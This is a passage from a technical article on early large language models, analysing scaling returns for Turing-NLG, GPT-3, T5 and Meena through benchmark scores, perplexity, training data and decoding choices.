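| 17 billion (Turing-NLG) to 175 billion (GPT-3, zero-shot) | 3.36 | 8.2 | 2.4 |

In April 2020 only the first three rows existed, and the gain per doubling roughly halves from each row to the next. If the latest rate of 1.4 points per doubling had continued, a model with 175 billion parameters would have scored about 73%, and further halving would have meant a lower score. The pessimistic reading was therefore reasonable on the LAMBADA evidence, even without GPT-2's misleading score.

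The perplexity results also suggest diminishing returns. Loss fell 2.4%, from 2.380 to 2.323, less than half the fall of just over 5% that the scaling law predicts for a model slightly more than twice the size. The predicted fall would have brought perplexity down to about 9.5. The exponent implied by Microsoft's step is about 0.033, down from 0.073 and then 0.055 for the two steps between NVIDIA's models. The scaling law's exponent is 0.076.

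The scaling law itself implies one kind of diminishing returns, because each doubling takes about twice as much compute as the last but cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute improvement shrinks. OpenAI knew this when it bet on the law. It would have been damaging to find that large models did worse than the law predicted. Turing-NLG did do worse, but its size may not have been the reason.

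### Too little text

The simple form of the scaling law assumes that a model has ample text to learn from. Megatron-LM's collection contained about 36 billion tokens, judging by the number of steps NVIDIA needed for one pass, and training went through it more than four times. Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted a formula for limited text, in which N is the number of parameters without embeddings and D is the number of tokens in the collection:

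L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The first term in the brackets represents the limit set by the model's size, and the second the limit set by the amount of text. As N grows with D fixed, only the first term shrinks, so each doubling of N helps less. For the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM, the terms are about 748 and 501. If Turing-NLG's text collection was as large as NVIDIA's, its terms are about 436 and 501, so the amount of text had become a greater limit than the model's size.

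| Step | Fall in loss predicted for 36 billion tokens | Actual fall on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million to 2.5 billion | 12.9% | 14.0% |
| 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 8.3 billion to 17 billion | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The match is surprisingly good, given that Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models and a different test text. Microsoft says only that it used "the same type of data" as NVIDIA, so the 36 billion tokens in the last row is an assumption. Still, the calculation suggests that someone who had read OpenAI's January paper could have predicted most of the slowdown. The remedy would have been to collect more text as well as enlarge the model. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from collections of about 500 billion.

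### A schedule that stopped early

The learning rate normally starts high and falls towards the end of training. While it is high, the parameters keep overshooting their best values. The loss usually drops as the rate falls and the adjustments become finer, so a model tested before then tends to look worse than it could.

Shoeybi and colleagues lowered Megatron-LM's learning rate from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ over 300,000 steps. Microsoft says it used the same schedule as NVIDIA, but reports a decay over 500,000 steps and only 300,000 steps of training. Both companies used a cosine curve, which falls fastest in the middle. On Microsoft's figures, Turing-NLG's learning rate would still have been between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁵ when training stopped, at least five times NVIDIA's final rate.

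If so, Microsoft compared a model that had not yet converged with one that had, and the comparison understates what doubling the size could do. This is an inference from two numbers in the announcement, and Microsoft does not discuss it. The 500,000 figure could also be a mistake. There is no later result to check the inference against, since Rajbhandari and colleagues still gave the perplexity as 10.21 in May.

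The starting learning rate may have been wrong too. Shoeybi and colleagues used one rate for all their models for simplicity, although they had found that tuning it for each model improved results. Microsoft adopted the same rate for a model twice as large. OpenAI lowered the rate as its models grew. Its 13-billion-parameter model used 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, a third lower than Turing-NLG's rate, even though it trained on larger batches, which usually tolerate a higher rate.

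### OpenAI's reply

Brown and colleagues responded to Bisk and colleagues in the GPT-3 paper, published about a month later. They described the earlier paper as a reflection on the 1.5% improvement from a doubling of model size, although it had made a broader comparison of three models. Brown and colleagues found scaling "still promising" because GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA zero-shot, 8 points above Turing-NLG, and 86.4% few-shot.

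The few-shot result depends on how LAMBADA is constructed. The answer is always the last word of a sentence, but an ordinary language model isn't given that information. It may therefore give a high probability to a word that continues the sentence without ending it, which counts as an error. GPT-2's filter was a crude remedy. Brown and colleagues instead rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put 15 solved ones in the prompt, from which the model could infer that the blank needed exactly one word.

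OpenAI trained its smaller models on the same 300 billion tokens, so their scores show the effect of size more clearly than any comparison between different companies' models.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 57.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 78.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 86.4% |

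With few-shot prompting, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG on LAMBADA by 10 points at less than a sixth of the size. The 6.7-billion-parameter version beat it even without examples. These results count against the claim that LAMBADA scores were stuck near 68%, and they also count against crediting GPT-3's lead to size alone. The 13-billion-parameter version, also smaller than Turing-NLG, scored 4.5 points higher zero-shot, so more than half of the full model's 8-point lead came from something other than having more parameters.

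The training text is a likely cause. OpenAI trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Microsoft and included two large collections of books. NVIDIA had deliberately left books out because LAMBADA's passages come from novels. Brown and colleagues found that a significant minority of these passages appeared in their training text because of a fault in the software meant to remove such overlaps, but their analysis suggested a negligible effect on the score. Training on fiction probably helped even without the copied passages.

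Within OpenAI's series, the zero-shot gain per doubling is 3.3 points from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters, 2.4 and 2.3 points over the next two steps, and only 1.0 from 13 to 175 billion. The 2.4 points per doubling between Turing-NLG and GPT-3 therefore overstates the effect of size, because it includes the benefit of better text. On this measure, returns did diminish even with more text.

Bisk and colleagues revised their passage for the version published in November 2020. They acknowledged that GPT-3's 8-point gain was impressive but noted that about a quarter of the test remained unsolved. They also dropped the statement that scaling was not the path forward, and predicted instead that it would bring further gains at a quickly decreasing rate. OpenAI's own zero-shot figures support the revised claim, and a later model also fits it. NVIDIA and Microsoft's joint successor to Megatron-LM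 and Turing-NLG was three times the size of GPT-3, but its few-shot score of 87.2% was only 0.8 points higher, according to *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

The few-shot results are harder to reconcile with diminishing returns. Worked examples cut the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10, so the ability to use them improved with size. The improvement was uneven, with few-shot accuracy jumping 21 points between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. One example wasn't enough to help GPT-3, which scored 72.5% with one, less than with none.

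Turing-NLG was well above the size at which examples in the prompt began to help OpenAI's models, so it might have scored much higher than 68% if Microsoft had prompted it the same way. Its published score reflects both what the model could predict and how Microsoft posed the question, and in early 2020 nobody had shown how much the prompt mattered.

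## What did Google's T5 show about size, training length and test scores?

Google published T5 in October 2019, four months before Microsoft announced Turing-NLG. Google's researchers first compared dozens of recent ideas for training language models, then combined the best of them in models of up to 11 billion parameters, whereas NVIDIA and Microsoft mainly enlarged an existing design. Google trained five sizes of T5 on the same number of tokens, which makes it the most careful study of size among the four projects. Larger versions scored higher on almost every test of language understanding, but the gains shrank as scores approached the human level, and size was only one of the reasons T5 did well.

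### One format for every task

T5, short for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", takes in text and produces text for every task, whereas BERT needs a new output layer for each one. A short prefix in the input identifies the task. MNLI, for example, tests whether one sentence follows from another. Given the task's name, the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", the correct output is "entailment". Raffel and colleagues would have marked an irrelevant word such as "hamburger" as wrong, but no trained model produced one. Numerical answers are also written as text, so a similarity score of 2.57 becomes "2.6".

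This format let the researchers use the same model, loss and training procedure for every task and change one thing at a time. They fine-tuned each model before testing it, so their scores measure how well a model learns from labelled examples rather than what it can do from a prompt.

The most important test collections here are GLUE and SuperGLUE. GLUE has nine tasks, and by the summer of 2019 the best systems had passed its estimated human score. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore assembled eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*. In one of them, a system must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, it must decide whether someone's body cast a shadow over the grass because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass.

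### Filling in blanks

GPT-2 and Megatron-LM learned by predicting the next token. T5 learned by restoring missing pieces of text, a method called span corruption. Take the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The training software removes "for inviting" and "last", and puts a numbered marker in each gap:

- **input:** Thank you (1) me to your party (2) week.
- **desired output:** (1) for inviting (2) last (3)

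The final marker shows that the output is complete. For the largest models, the software removed 15% of the tokens in the training text, in runs averaging three tokens. A sequence of 500 tokens would lose 75 tokens in 25 gaps. Because the model writes only the missing pieces, the outputs are short and training takes less computation.

Raffel and colleagues also tested the GPT approach. A decoder-only model trained on next-token prediction scored 73.8 on GLUE and 56.5 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning. An encoder-decoder that learned by filling in blanks scored 83.3 and 71.4. The encoder-decoder had twice as many parameters but used about the same computation. GPT-2's design therefore looked like the worse choice for anyone who planned to fine-tune.

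### The C4 data set

The training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects about 20 terabytes of web text a month. Much of this is menus, error messages and duplicates. The researchers took the April 2019 collection and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that did not appear to be in English, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. They also removed repeated passages and any page with a word from a list of obscene terms. The remaining 750 GB is called the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

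The same model scored 1.8 points lower on GLUE and 3.3 points lower on SuperGLUE when the researchers trained it on 6.1 terabytes of unfiltered text instead of the cleaned text.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues later examined C4's contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The largest source was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. The filter for obscene terms had removed about a fifth of the tokens that passed the other filters, disproportionately from text by and about minorities. C4 also contained some of the GLUE test questions, from under 2% to 54% depending on the task, but not their answers. This overlap may have helped T5 slightly, but it probably explains little of the difference in scores between the five sizes, because all of them trained on C4.

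Raffel and colleagues chose C4 for their final models partly because they thought it was large enough to supply a trillion tokens without repeats. In their audit, Dodge and colleagues counted only 156 billion tokens, which implies about six passes for a model trained mostly on C4. The two teams split text into tokens differently, but that can't account for a sixfold gap.

The repetition probably did little harm. In one of Raffel and colleagues' tests, a model trained on the same half-billion tokens 64 times scored 0.4 points lower on GLUE than one trained without repeated text, and slightly higher on SuperGLUE. With 4,096 repeats, the GLUE and SuperGLUE scores were 7 and 12 points lower, respectively. The test used a model with 220 million parameters, and the researchers warned that repetition might hurt larger models more.

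### How to spend four times the compute

The most direct test of scaling compared ways to use four times as much compute. The baseline was a model with 220 million parameters, trained on 34 billion tokens. The researchers tried longer training, larger batches (more text at each step), larger models, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
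|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| Same size, four times the training steps | 85.3 | 74.7 |
| Same size, batches four times larger | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| Twice the size, twice the steps | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Four times the size, same steps | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of four baseline models | 84.8 | 71.7 |

All of these raised the GLUE score, and the two options with a larger model did best on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Quadrupling the model's size beat quadrupling the training steps by only 0.6 points on GLUE, which could be chance, since ten repeats of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. On SuperGLUE the difference was 3.3 points and the standard deviation was 0.42, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The ensemble barely helped on SuperGLUE but did better than any other option at summarisation and at translation into German and Romanian.

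Increasing model size therefore helped somewhat more than increasing training length alone, but the best split between them was unclear. Doubling both gave the highest GLUE score, while using all the extra compute for a larger model gave the highest SuperGLUE score. Three months later, OpenAI published a scaling-law paper that recommended a split between these two. For four times the compute, it works out to a model about 2.6 times larger and 1.5 times the data.

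Google's experiment could not have produced that advice. It covered one starting size and one fourfold increase in compute, with a single run of each alternative, so it could not show whether the best split between size and training length changes as models grow. Raffel and colleagues did not fit a formula to their results. They also pointed out a difference not reflected in test scores, which is that a larger model is more expensive every time someone uses it, whereas longer training is a one-off expense.

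### From 60 million to 11 billion parameters

For their final models, the researchers combined their best choices and trained each size for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens. Each model therefore trained on about a trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Megatron-LM or Turing-NLG. The largest run took roughly 3.3 × 10²² operations, about four times as many as Megatron-LM's.

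| Version | Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English to German (BLEU) | English to Romanian (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Best earlier result | | 89.4 | 84.6 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

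T5-11B achieved the best published result on 18 of 24 tasks. Raffel and colleagues called its size the most important factor in its best scores. The smaller T5-3B beat the earlier records on only a few tasks, and its GLUE average was below the record.

The gain per doubling of parameters shrank with each step up in model size. On SuperGLUE, it was 6.9 points from T5-Small to T5-Base, then 3.4, 2.2 and 1.3 over the next three steps. On GLUE, it fell from 2.8 points to 0.9. Some of this decline is unavoidable because scores cannot exceed 100, so a model that already gets most questions right has little room to improve.

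The five versions differed in more than size. Google mixed labelled examples from the test tasks' training sets into pre-training, and gave larger models a higher proportion of unlabelled text because it expected them to overfit small data sets more easily. T5-11B also had an unusual shape, with the same number of layers and hidden size (1,024) as T5-Large, but feed-forward blocks with an inner width of 65,536, sixteen times T5-Large's. Google chose this shape because its processors were most efficient at large matrix multiplications. A differently shaped model with 11 billion parameters might have scored higher or lower.

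Translation was the clearest failure. T5 set no records in any of the three language pairs. On English to Romanian, a fiftyfold increase in size, from T5-Base to T5-11B, raised the score by only 0.1, leaving it more than ten points below the earlier record. English to French improved more, from 41.2 for T5-Base to 43.4 for T5-11B, just short of the record of 43.8.

Raffel and colleagues suggested that pre-training on English alone may have been part of the problem. Most of the best earlier systems had also used back-translation, which creates extra training examples by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. The best earlier system for Romanian had also been pre-trained on text in several languages. For Romanian, adding parameters did little to make up for these differences in training data and method.

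### Separating scale from the recipe

T5-11B differed from earlier models in size, training length and recipe: the task format, the method of removing words from the training text, the mixture of tasks and the fine-tuning procedure. Its record scores alone can't show how much each difference contributed. Raffel and colleagues therefore compared three models with 220 million parameters each, using validation questions instead of the final test sets.

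| Model | Training tokens | Recipe | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 billion | Original | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| Baseline-1T | 1 trillion | Original | 84.8 | 73.9 |
| T5-Base | 1 trillion | Improved | 86.0 | 75.6 |

Training on about 30 times more text raised scores by 1.5 points on GLUE and 2.5 on SuperGLUE. The improved recipe then added another 1.2 and 1.7 points, about two-fifths of the total gain, with the same model size and training length. So size does not explain all of T5-11B's lead over earlier systems.

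But size mattered more than the recipe. T5-11B scored 12.7 points higher than T5-Base on SuperGLUE, and both used the improved recipe. Google did not train an 11-billion-parameter model with the original recipe, so the control experiment can't show how much the improved recipe contributed at that size. Raffel and colleagues guessed that larger models benefited from it too.

The control also suggests that a small model soon stops benefiting from extra text. Baseline-1T trained on about seven times as much text as the earlier model with four times the baseline's training steps, but it scored slightly lower. The earlier model also had four times as much fine-tuning, which may have helped it. Still, these tests show no sign that the additional 900 billion tokens helped a model of 220 million parameters.

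### Close to the human score

When Wang and colleagues introduced SuperGLUE in May 2019, their best BERT-based system scored 71.5 against an estimated human score of 89.8. They expected the gap to be hard to close. Five months later, T5-11B scored 88.9.

The human figure is an average for ordinary people, not an upper limit. For several of the tasks, Wang and colleagues hired online workers, trained them briefly and had them answer a sample of the test questions. They took the other estimates from earlier studies. Nangia and Bowman (2019) arrived at the GLUE figure of 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet* by giving non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples of each task. T5-3B and T5-11B both scored higher.

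The close averages on SuperGLUE hide large differences between tasks:

| SuperGLUE task | Human | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| CB: whether a text supports a claim | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| COPA: causes and effects | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC: finding every correct answer to a question | 51.9 | 63.3 |
| ReCoRD: filling in a name missing from a news summary | 91.3 | 93.4 |
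| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning twice | 80.0 | 76.9 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 93.8 |

T5-11B scored below people on five of the eight tasks, but large leads on the other three raised its average. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the scoring of MultiRC and ReCoRD favoured machines. The model fell short of people's perfect scores on COPA and WSC, but matching them would have raised its average by only 1.4 points.

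This left SuperGLUE little room to show what a larger model could do. At T5's last rate of 1.3 points per doubling, a model ten times larger would have gained about four points, and the rate was falling. Scores above the human level are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect either better understanding or a better fit to the habits and mistakes of the people who wrote the answers. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, T5-11B gave the exact answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 82.3% for people, and Raffel and colleagues doubted further gains would mean anything.

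By the time *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) appeared, Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human average, and the report suggested that the benchmark might need a harder replacement. A company that judged progress by these tests would have seen little reason to pay for a much larger model, but the tests did not measure whether such a model would be useful for anything else.

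### Answering questions from memory

In February 2020, a follow-up study by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used a test with far more room for improvement. They asked T5 factual questions without giving it a passage or letting it search for one, which they compared to a closed-book exam. The model had to rely on what its parameters had stored during training.

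The researchers took questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which come from web searches, and TriviaQA, which comes from quiz websites. They fine-tuned each size of T5 on questions and answers, then counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted one, apart from minor differences such as capital letters and punctuation.

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
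|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with extra pre-training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Unlike the SuperGLUE gains, these did not shrink steadily as the model grew. Each doubling of size added about 3.8 points on TriviaQA between T5-Base and T5-Large, 4.0 between T5-Large and T5-3B, and 3.4 between T5-3B and T5-11B. On WebQuestions, the gain per doubling rose slightly, from 1.5 to 1.8. This was probably Google's best evidence that a model with more than 11 billion parameters would be noticeably better at some kind of task. OpenAI later tested GPT-3 on the same three sets of questions, and GPT-3 beat T5-11B on TriviaQA without fine-tuning.

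Roberts and Raffel (2020) report in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* that the T5 team lost a pub quiz to the model. Exact-match scores may understate the model's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had rejected, and found that only 62% were really wrong. One rejected answer named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center as the space shuttle's launch site, because the expected answer was "florida". After correcting for such cases and leaving out unanswerable questions, they estimated the model's accuracy at 57.8%.

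The last row of the table shows the effect of salient span masking, a technique that another Google team had developed. Ordinary span corruption removes words at random, so the model can fill many of the blanks using grammar or common phrases. Salient span masking removes a name or a date from a Wikipedia sentence, so the model has to recall a fact to restore it. With 100,000 additional steps of this training, T5-11B gained 10.4 points on TriviaQA, more than the 6.7 points gained by going from T5-3B to T5-11B.

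The improvement depended on the choice of words to remove. When Roberts and colleagues trained a similar model on the same Wikipedia sentences but removed words at random, they saw no significant improvement. *Studying Strategically* (2020), a paper on choosing which words to remove, argues that a good choice could matter even more than model size. On TriviaQA, the special training added more than the step from 3 to 11 billion parameters did, and on the other two collections the gains were equal. The best results came from combining the two methods, using the special training on the largest model.

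A more serious objection is that about a third of the test questions in Natural Questions closely resembled questions in its training set, as Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They examined an earlier version of T5-11B with the special training, which had learned from some additional questions and scored 36.6 overall. It got 77.2% of the repeated questions right, but only 9.4% of the questions whose answers did not appear in the training set.

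By these figures, repeated questions supplied roughly 70% of the model's correct answers on Natural Questions, so much of what looked like knowledge from pre-training was memory of the fine-tuning examples. Larger versions of T5 may have scored higher partly because they memorised those examples better, but Lewis and colleagues did not test the smaller versions, so their study doesn't show whether this happened. On WebQuestions, at least, the model did not rely entirely on overlap, since it still scored 22% on questions with answers that were not in the fine-tuning examples.

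### Larger models or cheaper ones

Raffel and colleagues thought scaling might well continue to work, because hardware was getting cheaper and more powerful. But they discussed this under the heading "The inconvenience of large models", and asked for research into getting better results from cheaper models. This was partly because pre-training is most useful to people with few labelled examples, who often can't afford much computation.

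The T5 team pointed to distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, ALBERT's parameter sharing, and sparse models as possible ways to make models more efficient. They also suspected that filling in blanks was an inefficient way to learn general knowledge, and hoped for a method that would not need a trillion tokens.

Roberts and colleagues reached a similar view from the question-answering results. They had set records only with models of about 11 billion parameters, which many users could not afford to run. Their model also generated made-up but plausible answers when its confidence was low, and they had no direct way to correct or remove a fact it had learned. Unlike a system that looks up documents, it could not show where an answer came from.

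## Did Meena show that lower perplexity means better conversation?

Of the four projects, only Google's Meena project compared perplexity with people's ratings of a model's replies. In January 2020, Google reported that among eight versions of this chatbot, those with lower perplexity tended to give more sensible and more specific replies. This was evidence that lowering perplexity could improve something people value. But the versions differed in more than size, and later chatbots gained much more from fine-tuning and better ways of choosing a reply than from extra parameters.

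### Why perplexity needed checking against people

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would help on practical tasks. They also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth does not show which inventions produced it.

Automatic scores had been poor measures of conversation quality. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared people's ratings of chatbot replies with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference answer. On conversations from Twitter, the best version of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no version had a statistically significant correlation. The raters themselves were consistent. When the researchers split them into two groups,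 the groups' scores had a correlation of about 0.95.

BLEU is a poor measure of conversation because a message can have many good replies. In one example, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The real reply was a refusal, so a chatbot that accepts and mentions a film about Turing scores zero. Perplexity penalizes this less, because a model can assign some probability to both accepting and refusing. Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their study, partly because it can't be calculated for chatbots that pick ready-made replies from a collection.

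A contest held in 2018 gave mixed evidence about perplexity. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report that the team Hugging Face's entry reached a perplexity of 16.3, far better than the next best score of 29.0, but came second with human judges. The results list no perplexity for the winner, so they don't show whether the judges preferred a chatbot with a worse score. The organisers still concluded that developers had to look beyond word-by-word measures, which miss repetition, inconsistency and a poor balance between asking and answering questions. Another automatic score, which measured word overlap, was nearly worthless, because a program that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entry on it.

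### A model trained only on conversation

Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. A message and its replies form a tree, and any path down the tree is a conversation. The model learned to predict each message from up to seven previous turns on its path. Adiwardana and colleagues removed messages that contained web addresses, came from accounts with "bot" in the name, recurred more than 100 times or were flagged as offensive by an automatic classifier. This left 867 million pairs of context and reply.

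The 2.6-billion-parameter model uses the Evolved Transformer, a transformer variant found by an automated search for architectures with lower perplexity. It reached a perplexity of 10.2, against 10.7 for the largest standard transformer the team trained for the same number of steps. Its loss was therefore 2% lower, an improvement that would otherwise require a model about 30% larger, based on the scaling law's exponent.

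Meena also had too little training text. The model began to overfit after many passes over the same 61 billion tokens. To counter this, the team used dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's internal values during training.

### Choosing one reply out of twenty

Decoding turns a language model's probabilities into a reply. Meena uses a decoding method called sample-and-rank. It generates 20 complete replies, drawing each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, and then keeps the reply with the highest probability.

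A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the random draws are. If *z* is the raw score that the model gives each possible token, the probability of token *i* at temperature *T* is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lower temperatures favour common words, and higher ones make rare words, such as names, more likely. Google used 0.88 for its main comparison, which would turn an 80-to-20 choice between two tokens into about 83 to 17.

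Adiwardana and colleagues compared sampling with beam search, a standard method that builds several likely replies in parallel and keeps the best. When the model was asked why it liked the ocean, beam search produced ten near-copies of two ideas, such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. The team argued that such free sampling works only if perplexity is low, because a poor model's random choices would often be nonsense.

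### Sensible and specific

To rate the replies, Google introduced the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA. Crowd workers first decide whether a reply makes sense in context. If it does, they decide whether it is specific to that context. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit many other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is also specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that are sensible and the percentage that are specific, so if 80 replies out of 100 are sensible and 50 are specific, the score is 65%.

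The second question penalises evasive replies. Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, more than the 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot with 762 million parameters. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, which gave it an SSA of 51%.

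Individual ratings were noisy. Five workers judged each reply, and they agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Together, these figures imply that raters would have agreed more than half the time by chance. Averages over many replies were much steadier. When Google evaluated its best base model seven times in each of two test settings, with new replies each time, the SSA had a standard deviation of only one or two percentage points.

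Raters also judged directly whether replies looked human. Across several chatbots and a human comparison, SSA accounted for 96% of the variation in those judgments. Sensibleness alone accounted for 99%, so specificity seems to have added little to what raters meant by "human-like", even though it was needed to show that GenericBot was a poor chatbot.

### Eight versions close to one line

Google tested each model in two ways. In the static test, each model replied to the same 1,477 contexts of one to three turns. In the interactive test, people chatted freely with each model in about 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns, which gave at least 700 rated replies per model.

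*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) compares eight versions of Meena. A straight line relating SSA to perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA between versions in the interactive test (R² = 0.93) and 94% in the static one (R² = 0.94). The two results are so close that the choice of contexts is unlikely to have produced them.

Meena (base), the best version without adjustments, had an interactive SSA of 72%. The full version, with improved decoding and filters, scored 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%, because 97% of their replies made sense but only 75% were specific. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two older chatbots with many hand-written or retrieved replies, each scored 56%, and DialoGPT scored 48%.

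Microsoft's XiaoIce scored 31%, but the comparison was unfair to it. Google's volunteers shared an account and could not reset the chatbot between conversations, and Microsoft had built it for long-term companionship. DialoGPT's score may also have been too low, because Microsoft had not released the model's decoding software and Google had to write a replacement. These problems affect Meena's lead over other chatbots but not the correlation, which involves only versions of Meena.

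Adiwardana and colleagues contrasted their result with BLEU's failure, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether a score could distinguish good replies from bad ones, while the Meena study tested whether a score could rank whole models after averaging over hundreds of replies. Averaging removes most of the noise in the ratings, so it tends to produce much higher correlations. BLEU might also have correlated better with human ratings if Liu and colleagues had compared model averages.

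### What else differed between the versions

The eight versions differed in more than size. Google varied the number of layers and attention heads, the number of training steps, and whether the model used the Evolved or the standard transformer. It also trained some versions by distillation from another model. The result therefore links conversation quality to perplexity, and only indirectly to size.

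The scaling law published the same month predicted that larger models would have lower perplexity. Together with Meena's finding that versions with lower perplexity conversed better, this suggests that larger models will converse better. That inference assumes that a fall in perplexity has the same benefit whatever causes it. Meena gives the assumption some support, since versions that differed in several ways still fell close to one line. But eight versions are too few to separate the effects of so many changes.

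Eight models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If they had been a random sample of possible models, the 95% confidence interval for an R² of 0.93 would run from about 0.65 to 0.99. But all eight were trained on the same conversations and used the same decoding settings, so the result might not hold for a model trained on books or web pages.

No version of Meena had a perplexity below 10.2, so the results left open what would happen at lower perplexities, which was the question that mattered for larger models. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a human-level SSA was "potentially within reach" through better perplexity, but later in the same paper they wrote that it was unclear whether SSA would keep rising as perplexity fell.

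Even if Meena did show this, SSA covers only part of what people want from a conversation. The fixed contexts were mostly small talk about hobbies, opinions and feelings, and included no arithmetic or factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. The team suggested that future measures might cover humour, empathy, deep reasoning and knowledge. Meena is therefore limited evidence for a general-purpose model like GPT-3, whose value would depend on much more than small talk.

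### Better ratings at the same perplexity

Google's own experiments show that a chatbot can improve with no change in perplexity. When the software drew 20 candidate replies instead of one, SSA rose by about 10 points. Drawing 400 made the replies less sensible than drawing 20, so people do not always prefer the reply to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The rise from 72% to 79% also came from changes outside the trained network. Restricting each random draw to the 40 most likely tokens, with the temperature at 1, added two points. The other five came from a rule that discarded any candidate response that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. About a third of the base model's conversations had become repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena kept replying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the user accused it of lying. Together the two changes closed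 half of the 14-point gap between the base model and people.

Perplexity could hardly have revealed this fault, because it measures how well the model predicts the next token in conversations that people wrote, where the context contains none of the model's own repetition. In live use, the model's replies become part of the context, and one repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely.

### BlenderBot

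Facebook published a rival chatbot, BlenderBot, three months after Meena. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained models with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then fine-tuned the models on smaller collections of conversations that emphasised personality, knowledge and empathy. The 2.7-billion-parameter model roughly copied Meena's dimensions.

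Raters compared a complete BlenderBot conversation with one of Meena's, rather than scoring single replies. One question was which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, and another was which sounded more human. The table gives the share of comparisons that BlenderBot won. The perplexities are averages over the four fine-tuning collections.

| BlenderBot version | Perplexity | Preferred for a long conversation | Sounded more human |
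|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, no fine-tuning | 13.7 | 53% | 56% |
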